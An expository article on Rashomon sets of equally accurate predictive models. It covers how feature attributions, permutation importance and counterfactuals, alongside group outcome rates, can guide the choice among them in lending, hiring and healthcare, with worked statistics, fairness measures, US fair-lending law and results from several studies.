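# Using explanations to choose between equally accurate models

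## Why equally accurate models can differ, and what an explanation can show

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, for estimating an outcome such as whether a borrower will repay. Organisations that use such models in lending, hiring, medicine or criminal justice usually train several and deploy the one that scores best on cases held back for testing. This makes sense when one model is clearly the best, but often many score about the same. Those models can still treat groups of people differently, depend on different inputs and fail in different circumstances. One way to choose among them is to use explanations, which describe how a model arrives at its outputs.

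In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO released a dataset for a competition, with 23 facts about each person's credit history and whether they defaulted on a loan. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of model on this dataset. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, classified 73.1% of test cases correctly, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, classified 72.3% correctly. Each figure is uncertain by more than two percentage points, so the gap means little. The researchers then scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse each model became.

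| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Credit inquiries, last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (RBF kernel) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The last three columns give the factor by which a model's loss (a numerical measure of its errors) rises when the input loses its meaning. A value of 1.00 means no effect. The boosted trees rely on an outside risk estimate that logistic regression hardly uses, and logistic regression relies on how much of their available credit people have drawn. The accuracy column does not show which of the two models a lender should deploy.

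### The Rashomon set

Researchers call the collection of near-best models a Rashomon set. To define one, a developer fixes a class of models F (all decision trees up to a certain depth, say) and a loss L. Let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε, the set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The tolerance is the largest gap in performance at which two models still count as equally accurate, and its size strongly affects which models qualify. For example, suppose we measure loss by the error rate and treat FICO's seven models as the whole class. The best model has an error rate of 26.2%. A tolerance of two percentage points includes six of the seven and excludes only the random forest, at 30.3%. A tolerance of one point includes only two models and excludes the boosted trees as well.

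Definitions of a Rashomon set vary slightly. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) sets the tolerance relative to the best loss, so a 1% tolerance would put the ceiling on loss at about 26.5% here and leave only one model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) starts from a reference model that already performs satisfactorily, so the developer doesn't have to find the best one. Anyone comparing two published Rashomon sets should check which definition the researchers used.

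Requiring models to be equally accurate limits how many mistakes each one makes, but not which applicants it gets wrong. Two yes-or-no models disagree on an applicant when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 27% of applicants, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% of applicants, when their mistakes coincide, to 54%, when their mistakes don't overlap.

Sets of almost equally accurate models are often large on noisy tabular data, meaning tables of facts about cases whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Whether a borrower defaults, for example, depends on illnesses and layoffs that no application form records. This limits how accurate any model can be, and many different rules can come close to that limit. According to Rudin and colleagues, noise in the outcomes makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, which widens the gap between performance in training and in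 testing. Developers who notice the gap switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction of all possible models is close to the best. Rudin and colleagues expect this in loan default, hospital readmission and criminal reoffending, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise describes the effect as prevalent in predicting reoffending. But the set can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the outcomes with no noise.

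*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) proves that models approaching the best possible predictor must approach one another, but working models are a long way from that limit. Developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, whose details depend more on random choices made in training, so a gain in accuracy can bring more disagreement about individuals. This is in slight tension with the argument that simple classes have large Rashomon sets, but the two groups of researchers measure different things. Rudin and colleagues measure the fraction of a class that is near-optimal, while Black and colleagues measure how often accurate models disagree about a case.

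### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a signed number for its contribution to one prediction. For a rejected loan applicant, it might show that heavy card debt counted strongly towards rejection and a long credit history counted weakly against it. Two common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Both methods work on any type of model, and both describe its behaviour around a single case, so an input that matters a lot for one applicant may matter little across all applicants.

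Permutation importance, the measure in the table above, describes a model as a whole. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each person receives someone else's value, and records how much the loss rises. The result can show that a model's accuracy depends on credit inquiries, but not whether more inquiries raise or lower anyone's score. It also does not show that an input causes the outcome. In the FICO data, the share of credit in use is very important to one model and irrelevant to another that predicts at least as well, so its importance is a fact about the model rather than about borrowers.

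A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to a case that would have altered the decision. Black and colleagues give the example of an applicant who would have received the loan if their annual income had been $10,000 higher. US law already requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and some scholars have proposed counterfactuals as a way to comply. A counterfactual is useful to applicants only if they can act on it, and they cannot act on one that requires them to be younger. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that developers look for an equally accurate model that relies less on things people cannot change, rather than look for a more convenient explanation of the model they have.

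### Terms for unequal treatment

A protected feature is a characteristic whose use in decisions is restricted by law. In US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected feature. Zip code is the standard example because it is a good predictor of race in many cities.

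Two measures of group difference recur below. The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group. Equal opportunity is the condition that, among people who would repay, each group has the same chance of approval. A model can meet one standard and do badly on the other. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in the first and 500 in the second would repay. In both groups, a lender's model approves 75% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. The model satisfies equal opportunity exactly, but it approves 620 applicants in the first group and 425 in the second, so its adverse impact ratio is 0.69.

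US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deciding on the basis of a protected feature, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral rule that produces unjustified group differences. Disparate impact is now in dispute. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them for credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under ECOA, had long allowed for them. In April 2026 it reversed that position in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which provides that the statute does not authorise disparate-impact liability. Two organisations sued in October to challenge the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a report for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. The Justice Department's Office of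 Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Employers' liability would remain even without those guidelines, according to the legal analysis in Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026).

### How the idea developed

Breiman (2001) named the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film in which four people agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. He asked readers to imagine searching for the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 candidates, and usually many have an error within 1% of the lowest. He printed three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He was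 concerned about scientific inference, because each equation implies a different account of which variables matter. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that analysts would be unable to determine which model generated their data. Breiman suggested averaging many competing models, which leaves open what to do when an organisation wants a single model that it can defend.

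The use of explanations to choose between models began with LIME. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) offered the method partly for this purpose and tested that use with people. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. It got 94% of held-out posts right, and a practitioner who saw only that figure would have had good reason to deploy it. But LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group.

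In their work on fairness, Black and colleagues distinguish procedural multiplicity, where equally accurate models differ in their internal workings, from predictive multiplicity, where the models also give different answers for the same people. Both kinds give developers room to reduce group differences without losing accuracy. They also make a rejection harder to justify to someone whom an equally good model would have accepted. Part of their argument was that, under the official commentary on ECOA as it stood in 2022, a lender that passed over an equally accurate and less discriminatory model risked liability. The CFPB's new rule removes much of that legal pressure on lenders, at least while it stands, but does not affect the technical argument.

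*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations as a way to tell apart models whose outputs look alike, so that one can be selected on criteria beyond accuracy. Its condition is that someone must first check the explanation itself, and it proposes a method for doing so. For one patient whom a neural network classed as diabetic, two explanations of the same prediction conflicted, with SHAP counting body mass index as evidence against diabetes and LIME counting it as evidence for diabetes.

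Rudin and colleagues argue that developers should by default deploy a model that people can read directly, because Rashomon sets on noisy tabular data tend to contain simple models. On the FICO data, a decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72% accuracy. The argument is strong where a simple model exists, and using a readable model removes the worry about whether an explanation of it is true. But a lender who accepts this advice still has to choose between models, because the same researchers found a simple points-based score that matched the tree's accuracy and worked in a completely different way.

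### Three questions for each candidate

A candidate is a model from the Rashomon set that an organisation is considering for deployment. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a general definition of multiplicity, in which two models are close on every chosen measure of performance but differ by more than a set amount on at least one other measure. For deployment, the relevant other measures concern whom the model favours, what it relies on and where it will fail.

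A performance table can show whom a model favours if it breaks the results down by group. Overall accuracy does not show this, but approval and error rates for each group do. Calculating these rates requires only simple counts on the test data and a record of each person's group, so no explanation of the model is needed.

A table of outcomes cannot show what a model relies on. Black and colleagues cite two credit models that gave identical predictions for every person in the data, so all their accuracy figures and approval rates would match. But the explanation for one rested on gender, and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments. Organisations that must avoid using a protected feature have the most need of this information, which the table lacks.

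A table only partly shows where a model will fail. Test scores are good evidence about future cases that resemble the test cases. Standard theory assumes this resemblance, and so treats equally complex models in the set as interchangeable. That assumption is often wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that used the number would score well in testing, because the held-back cases shared the same flaw, but would lose that advantage with new patients. An attribution would list the ID number among the reasons for a prediction, where a doctor or data manager could spot it. Most inputs are less obviously out of place, so someone who knows how the data were produced has to judge whether the pattern will last.

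## Assembling candidates and deciding when they are equally accurate

A developer needs several candidate models and a rule for deciding which are accurate enough. The developer should set the rule first, because it determines which models qualify.

### Choosing the measure and the tolerance

The performance measure should match the decision that the model will support. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so a wrongly approved loan counts the same as a wrongly refused one. Cross-entropy loss, the measure in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), scores the predicted probabilities and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. It suits a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk. A hospital with 100 places on a care programme needs to know how many of the 100 patients it selects should be there. Jain, Wang and colleagues point out in *Allocation Multiplicity*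 (2025) that a model whose probabilities cluster around 0.5 can have a poor loss and still rank patients well enough to fill the places correctly. A Rashomon set built on loss would exclude that model. Lenders also learn who repaid only among the applicants they approved, so accuracy on past loans leaves out everyone they refused.

A test score is an estimate, whatever the measure. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test cases correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 77.5% to 82.5%. With the same accuracy on 10,000 test cases, the interval would be 79.2% to 80.8%.

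Comparing two models on the same cases can be more precise, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose two yes-or-no models disagree on 100 of the 1,000 cases, and the first is right on 55 of these and the second on 45. The first is one percentage point more accurate, but the standard error of that difference is also about one point (√100 / 1,000), so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from one point in favour of the second model to three points in favour of the first. If the models disagreed on only 20 cases, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points either way, instead of about two.

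A tolerance smaller than the sampling error is arbitrary. On 1,000 cases, a tolerance of half a point amounts to five cases, and a different sample of 1,000 would often put a different group of models within it. A developer who wants a tighter tolerance needs a larger test set. The organisation also has to decide how many extra wrong decisions it can accept, which limits how wide the tolerance can be. A two-point loss in accuracy that a small test cannot detect would still mean 2,000 more wrong decisions on 100,000 applications.

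The Rashomon set grows very quickly as the tolerance widens. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, treat each possible pattern of yes-or-no decisions on a dataset as a model. For German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 percentage points increases the number of qualifying patterns from about 5 × 10^65 to 6 × 10^119. They suggest that a company looking for a fairer model set the tolerance as high as it can, but expect accuracy to fall by the full tolerance, because almost all the patterns lie at the outer edge of the set. The ordinary logistic regressions they trained lost much less accuracy, about 40% of the tolerance on German Credit and 2% on their largest dataset.

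A wider tolerance also puts more people's outcomes in doubt. If someone's true probability of a positive outcome is p, the share of qualifying patterns that reverse the best model's decision about them is approximately

q = 1 / (1 + exp(C × |2p − 1|))

where C falls as the tolerance rises. On German Credit, with a tolerance of 0.1 points, only applicants with a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6 have any real chance of a reversal. With a tolerance of 2 points the range extends from 0.1 to 0.9, and an average of 12% of decisions change.

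### Retraining

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* divides methods for exploring a Rashomon set into three types: enumerating it, sampling from it, and searching it for a model with a desired property. Most developers start with a simple form of sampling, retraining the same kind of model with a new random seed, a new data split or new settings.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on data about income, employment and mortgages. They repeatedly drew samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. They put the computing cost of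 about four million models at $165. A lender with millions of records would pay more per model and would probably see less variation, since models trained on larger samples tend to be more alike.

The benefits of retraining diminished quickly. After about 60 models, each new one improved the best gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. Hays and colleagues also offer a rule for stopping. Let u be the smallest gap found after t models. The expected gain from another model is the chance that it beats u, multiplied by how much it would then improve on u. That improvement cannot exceed u, because the gap cannot fall below zero. The chance is at most

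p(t) = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

with confidence 1 − δ. The developer stops when u × p(t) drops below the smallest gain that would justify the cost of training another model. With 95% confidence and a best gap of five percentage points, the limit on the expected gain is about 0.56 points after 61 models and 0.05 points after 1,001. This is a cautious rule, and in the experiments it typically trained tens of models too many. It also covers only the training procedure in use, so a developer who satisfies it may still find a better model by changing the inputs or the class of model.

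Leaving out one input at a time is a more systematic kind of retraining. The FICO credit data have 23 inputs, so this takes 23 extra models, and it shows which inputs a model can do without. Leaving out every possible pair would take 253 models, and trying every subset would take more than eight million. A model can often reconstruct a missing input from the others, so the new model may not work very differently.

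The number of models is a poor measure of how much choice they offer. Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital choosing 250 of 1,000 patients for a care programme. Training neural networks on different resamples of the data produced about 1,000 near-best models, and each selected a different set of patients. A method that needs less computation, which shuffles the order of the training data and saves a copy of the network after each pass, produced almost as many models but only about 75 different selections. Adjusting the weights of a finished network produced about 54 selections.

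### Enumeration, sampling and optimisation

For some simple classes, such as rule lists (if-then rules applied in order) and sparse decision trees (trees with few branches), a program can list every model in the Rashomon set. The program builds each model piece by piece. At every stage it calculates the lowest error that any completed version could achieve, and it discards all those versions if that error is outside the tolerance. A developer with the full list can say for certain that no other model in the class has a smaller group gap on the data. But the list may be too long to compute or store, and nobody can enumerate the neural networks in a Rashomon set.

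Random sampling shows what a typical member of the set is like. Dai and colleagues start from the most accurate pattern of decisions and go through the people in random order. If the tolerance leaves room to reverse a person's decision, they toss a coin to decide whether to reverse it. Otherwise, the person keeps the original decision. They ran 10,000 rounds at each tolerance, discarded the first 500 and kept every tenth pattern after that, for a total of 950 samples.

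Optimisation finds the extremes of the set without listing its members. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, first have a solver find the lowest error L(f*) in a class of models F. The solver then looks for the model f that will

minimise D(f), subject to L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε and size(f) ≤ α

where D is one group's rate of positive predictions minus the other's, and α limits the model's complexity. Maximising D gives the opposite extreme. When the solver finishes, it has proved that every qualifying model lies between the two. Earlier methods of this kind replaced the error rate with a smoother function that is easier to optimise, and Langlade and colleagues argue that this made the Rashomon set look smaller than it is.

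They tested the method on census incomes, credit-card defaults in Taiwan and reoffending in Florida. The two model classes were scoring systems, which add up whole-number points, and decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can rejoin. For the Taiwanese data, the table gives the predicted default rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points. A negative number means the model predicts default more often for women.

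| Class of model | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, up to 15 coefficients | −16.0 to 5.9 | −18.5 to 7.7 | −21.5 to 12.0 | −23.6 to 13.7 |
| Scoring system, up to 9 coefficients | No model qualifies | −9.8 to −1.7 | −12.4 to −0.9 | −17.6 to 5.3 |
| Decision diagram, up to 7 internal nodes | −27.9 to 19.3 | −28.0 to 20.0 | −31.0 to 22.9 | −33.0 to 24.4 |

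These tolerances are smaller than they look because they are percentages of the gap between the best model's error and the error from always predicting the more common outcome. If those errors were 18% and 22%, a 5% tolerance would be 0.2 percentage points.

With at most nine coefficients and a tolerance of 10% or less, even the most favourable scoring system predicted default more often for women than for men. Langlade and colleagues call discrimination under those limits "certifiably inevitable" and suggest that a company could use such a result to argue that the disparity is a business necessity. That goes too far, because the averages come from five training samples of 500 people each, and the average of −0.9 points has a standard deviation of 10.8 points. The proof therefore applies to those samples, not to borrowers in general. The result also depends on the class of model, because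 decision diagrams could favour either group at every tolerance.

Computing time limits this approach too. Even with 500 training cases, some searches reached a one-hour limit and had to restart from earlier solutions. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) says that investigators lack efficient ways to find equally accurate but less biased models. Optimisation now provides one for small, readable models, but not yet for the larger models that many companies use.

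### How much deliberate selection gains

Dai and colleagues compared deliberate selection with an arbitrary pick on three datasets. German Credit concerns loan risk, Adult concerns whether each of 46,443 people earns more than $50,000, and Heritage Health concerns whether each of 184,308 patients will spend time in hospital. They measured the gap as the difference in positive prediction rates between men and women in the first two datasets, and between people over and under 60 in the third.

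Their search reverses individual decisions while keeping the total expected loss of accuracy within the tolerance. Reversing the decision for someone with probability p reduces the expected number of correct answers by |2p − 1|, which is 0.04 at a probability of 0.52 and 0.8 at a probability of 0.9. Among the reversals that narrow the gap, the program makes those with the smallest reductions first, and stops when the gap is gone or the tolerance is used up. Finding the fairest model is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in every case, but this version takes little longer than sorting the people by the size of the reduction.

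On German Credit and Heritage Health, the search eliminated the gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, it lowered accuracy by just over two points, which is within the range that case studies of such searches have considered acceptable. A model drawn at random within the same accuracy tolerance was much less fair. Drawing many models and keeping the fairest helped on some datasets. On German Credit, with a two-point tolerance, the fairest of 40 random models would have a gap about 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. On Heritage Health, drawing random patterns of decisions barely reduced the gap, and drawing random logistic regressions reduced it more.

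These results are good evidence that an arbitrary pick wastes an opportunity, but a lender shouldn't expect to close its gap with so little loss of accuracy. Reversing the decisions that reduce accuracy least in each group is equivalent to giving each group its own cut-off, such as approving women at a predicted probability of 0.47 and men at 0.52. A lender would have to use each applicant's sex to do this, which might count as disparate treatment, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that legal scholars disagree about how far the law allows it. They also calculated the accuracy loss from estimated probabilities rather than actual outcomes. On German Credit, the loss is well within sampling error, since the best model's accuracy of 73.7% on 1,000 people is uncertain by about 2.7 points.

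Removing a gap between groups can also reverse decisions for a larger share of one group than the other. On German Credit, the search removed the gap at a tolerance of 0.4 points by reversing decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Random models with the same tolerance reversed decisions for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. Women are the smaller group in that dataset, so each reversal shifts their average more.

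### Checking the gain on new data

A developer who examines many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap will tend to pick a model whose measured gap is, by chance, smaller than its true gap. For example, suppose 60 models all have a true gap of ten percentage points, and the developer tests each on a fresh sample of 500 people per group, with each model approving about half of them. The standard error of each measured gap is about 3.2 points, so the smallest of the 60 will typically be about three points, even though no model is fairer than any other. Developers usually test all the models on the same people, so the models share much of the sampling error and the effect is smaller. Hays and colleagues expect the effect to matter most when data are scarce, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that looked less discriminatory in development became more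 discriminatory in use.

The developer can avoid this problem by dividing the data into three parts. The developer trains models on the first part, chooses among them on the second, and measures the chosen model's accuracy and group gap once on the third. If the result is disappointing and the developer chooses another model, the third part has been used for selection, and the developer needs new data for the final measurement. The final part also has to be large. With 500 people per group and approval rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus six percentage points, which is too wide to confirm most improvements.

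Dai and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind. They divided Adult into three parts, using one to estimate probabilities, one to set the cut-offs and one to measure the result, and repeated this for all six ways of assigning the parts to these roles. The gaps in positive predictions and false positives differed from the original results by less than 0.008 on average, though gaps in true positives varied more. This is encouraging for their method, which sets only one cut-off per group, but a developer who picks one of several thousand retrained models is more likely to be misled by chance.

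Regulators have the same difficulty when they ask whether a company overlooked a better model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tests statistically whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, because regulators have only finite data. A rival model that looks slightly fairer on one sample does not establish that an alternative exists.

### What the candidates can miss

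Jain and colleagues question whether a Rashomon set contains the choices that matter when places are scarce. They call a selection of people an allocation, and count two allocations as equally useful if they include the same number of qualified people. There are more than 3.2 million ways to choose ten people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally useful. But if every near-best model ranks the applicants similarly, choosing each model's top ten will produce only a few of these allocations.

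They tested this on a semi-synthetic version of records from a US hospital that selected patients for extra care. A patient counted as qualified if they would have at least one, two or three chronic illnesses in the following year, depending on the simulation. The researchers ran 250 simulations of each scenario, each with 1,000 patients, and collected near-best models in four ways: using different inputs, resampling the training data, shuffling its order and adjusting the weights of a trained network.

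As a measure of discrimination, they divided the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients by the average among the selected white patients. A ratio above 1 means Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get a place. The fairest allocation from any of the four methods had a ratio of around 1.2, while an equally useful allocation that took the sickest patients first had a ratio of about 0.9. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients received no place from any model.

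The hospital could not have chosen the allocation with a ratio of 0.9, because finding it requires knowing who will be ill next year. The comparison therefore shows how far the models fall short of that allocation, but not how much a better search would help. One cause is the data. Among equally sick patients, all the near-best models gave Black patients lower scores than white patients. More retraining on the same inputs is unlikely to correct that, so the hospital would need better information about patients' health. It could also use a partial lottery, which gives three-quarters of the places to the highest-scoring patients and draws the rest at random from those just below. In most of the scenarios, the lottery did slightly better than the four methods on both the illness ratio and the variety of people selected, though it usually lowered the share of places that went to qualified patients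 by about one percentage point or less.

### Combining models instead of choosing one

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, argue against relying on a single model. They train many models on resamples of the same data and measure how often two of them agree about each person. If 95 of 100 models would approve an applicant, two random models agree about 90% of the time. If only 70 would approve, two random models agree about 58% of the time, and the applicant's outcome depends heavily on which model the lender deployed. They propose combining the models' predictions in an ensemble that abstains when the predictions are too inconsistent. The lender then has to decide those cases another way, such as by having a person review them.

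Jain and colleagues reply that combining models does not add choices that all of them miss. In their hospital simulation, an ensemble selected older patients on average than a random choice among the equally useful allocations did. They also argue that a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, and that any near-best model serves those purposes. They accept that using one model can be unfair for other reasons, for example when many organisations adopt it and they all refuse the same people.

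The first reply is a good reason not to treat an ensemble as a neutral summary of all the options, but it applies equally to any single model from the same set. The second reply does little to help an applicant whom most of the other models would have approved, and who can reasonably ask why this model made the decision. Abstention at least identifies such applicants. It also has drawbacks, because reviewers may be inconsistent too, and review does not add places when they are limited. Abstention may also burden some groups more than others, because models disagree about them more. A developer can include an ensemble among the candidates and explain its predictions with LIME or SHAP, but choosing it means giving up a model that people can read directly.

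## Comparing group outcomes, and what explanations add

A developer who wants the fairest of several equally accurate models can compare how often each model approves people in each group and choose the one with the smallest gap. Explanations seem unnecessary for this purpose because they are less direct and may be wrong.

### When group outcomes are enough

This objection is right if the organisation has reliable records of each person's group, tests the models on people like those it will make decisions about, and cares only about the size of the gap. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, propose a method that relies on measurement alone. It suits an organisation that has to choose between models while it is already handling cases, such as a hospital with three models for predicting readmission. Each model's score is

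U = accuracy − λ × gap − cost

where the gap is the difference in positive prediction rates between two groups, the cost is the price of a prediction, and λ is the weight that the organisation gives to fairness. Suppose one model is 80% accurate with a gap of ten percentage points, another is 78% accurate with a gap of two points, and they cost the same. The second model scores higher if λ is above 0.25.

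The method sends each case to one model and updates its estimates of that model's accuracy and gap. To choose a model for the next case, it draws a plausible score for each model at random and picks the model with the highest, so a model with few results still gets a chance. It doesn't use any model's internals, but it requires every person's group, and its estimates improve slowly for small groups. In the worst-case guarantee, one part of the loss from having to estimate the gap grows with 1/√π, where π is the smaller group's share of cases. That part is about three times as large when the smaller group makes up 5% of cases as when it makes up half.

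### When they are not enough

A lender without records of applicants' race can estimate it from surnames and addresses, but errors in the estimates distort the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose a model approves 80% of one group and 60% of another of the same size, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.75. If the lender assigns a random 20% of each group to the wrong one, it will measure approval rates of 76% and 64%, and a ratio of 0.84. Many firms treat 0.8 as the minimum, so the model would wrongly appear to pass. An explanation doesn't correct this error, because tracing a gap to particular inputs requires the same group labels. It can only show a reviewer whether the model depends on inputs already known to be proxies for race.

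Gaps can also change when the applicants change. Suppose a lender expands into a city where many people have short credit histories. Two models with the same gap among its present customers may have different gaps there if one relies heavily on the length of credit history. An attribution would alert the lender to this risk early. But approval rates depend only on the models' decisions, so the lender could run both models on a sample of applicants from the new city before anyone there has borrowed or repaid. If it knows the applicants' groups, it can measure the gaps directly, which is better evidence than the explanation.

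The size of a gap does not show what caused it. A lender may need to know the cause to correct faulty data or defend the model. Where the law allows a disparate-impact claim, the lender has to show that the practice behind the gap serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.

Some rules concern inputs rather than outcomes. A model that uses race can break the rule against disparate treatment even if it approves every group at the same rate. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary by a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, lenders sometimes exclude inputs that correlate so closely with a protected feature that they might count as a pretext for discrimination. Explanations help to identify which of these inputs are important to the model. But existing tools rate individual inputs and cannot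 directly identify the combinations that a complex model builds internally, and these combinations might also act as proxies for a protected feature.

### Do explanations lead to fairer models?

Knowing which inputs contribute to a gap between groups might help a developer build a model with a smaller gap. US lenders have traditionally identified the inputs that contribute most to a disparity, then removed or modified them. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between FinRegLab and Stanford, tested this approach on credit-card lending.

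The researchers used credit-bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, about half for training and half for testing. The models predicted whether an applicant would go bankrupt or seriously default on any card within two years. The records did not include race, so the researchers estimated it from names and locations. They then compared Black and Hispanic applicants, whom they called the minority group, with non-Hispanic white applicants. Four companies supplied six of the models, and the researchers trained four more, which the table describes.

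| Model | Inputs | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The standardised gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted risks, divided by the standard deviation of all the predictions. The adverse impact ratio depends on the approval cut-off, which the researchers set separately for each model so that approved applicants would have a predicted default rate of 5%.

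A lender could use this table to choose a model without any explanations. The large neural network's adverse impact ratio is eight points higher than the boosted trees', and its AUC is only 1.1 points lower. But their standardised gaps are almost the same, which suggests that much of the neural network's advantage depends on where the lender sets the cut-off.

Seven companies that sell tools for analysing models took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added open-source tools based on SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Six companies attempted the first task, which was to name the ten inputs that contributed most to each model's disparity. Most of the tools combined an input's importance to the model and its correlation with race. For the second task, five companies proposed models with smaller disparities and similar accuracy, and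 the researchers added a method of their own.

Two of the companies proposed removing the inputs most related to the disparity, and a third proposed changing the weights of the training cases. The other two companies and the researchers used automated searches. The researchers trained models to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and the standardised gap, and varied the weight to produce a range of models. One company combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses the disparities in the first and feeds the result back into training. The other company tried many combinations of inputs and training settings without using race, and left fairness to be measured afterwards.

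On the boosted trees, one attempt at removing inputs narrowed the disparity but greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the disparity. Changing the weights of training cases had almost no effect. The automated searches raised the adverse impact ratio by about ten points and lowered the AUC by about 2.5 points. With a cut-off of 20% predicted risk, the original models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of the others. The fairest models from the three searches approved 10, 11 and 20 percentage points more minority applicants, and 2, 0 and 8 points more of the others. They also approved more loans that went bad, and the false approval rate for minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 points.

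These alternatives were less accurate than the originals, so the experiment does not show how much a lender can gain within a Rashomon set. A lender with a tolerance of one point of AUC would have to reject the fairest models, although each search also produced less extreme ones. Some of the people FinRegLab consulted suggested that a practical tolerance is the range of performance a lender already accepts when it validates a model.

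In the logistic regression, removing inputs sometimes improved accuracy and occasionally narrowed the disparity. But that model had only 44 inputs, so the researchers replaced the removed ones with others from the full set, and they attribute part of the improvement to the replacements. Removing inputs gave inconsistent results on the companies' own models too.

The researchers also tested the alternatives on a different mix of applicants, with more from areas with many Black and Hispanic households. The minority share rose from 20% to 28%, and default rates rose in both groups. Accuracy and fairness both got worse, but the alternatives from the automated searches were still clearly fairer than the original models. The companies then searched again using data from the new population, first without group labels and later with them. Only two automated methods took part, and both still found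 good alternatives without the labels, though the same improvement in fairness lowered the AUC by one or two points more than it did with labels. This is encouraging for lenders with incomplete records, but the companies had seen group labels for the original population and could use them to predict the missing ones.

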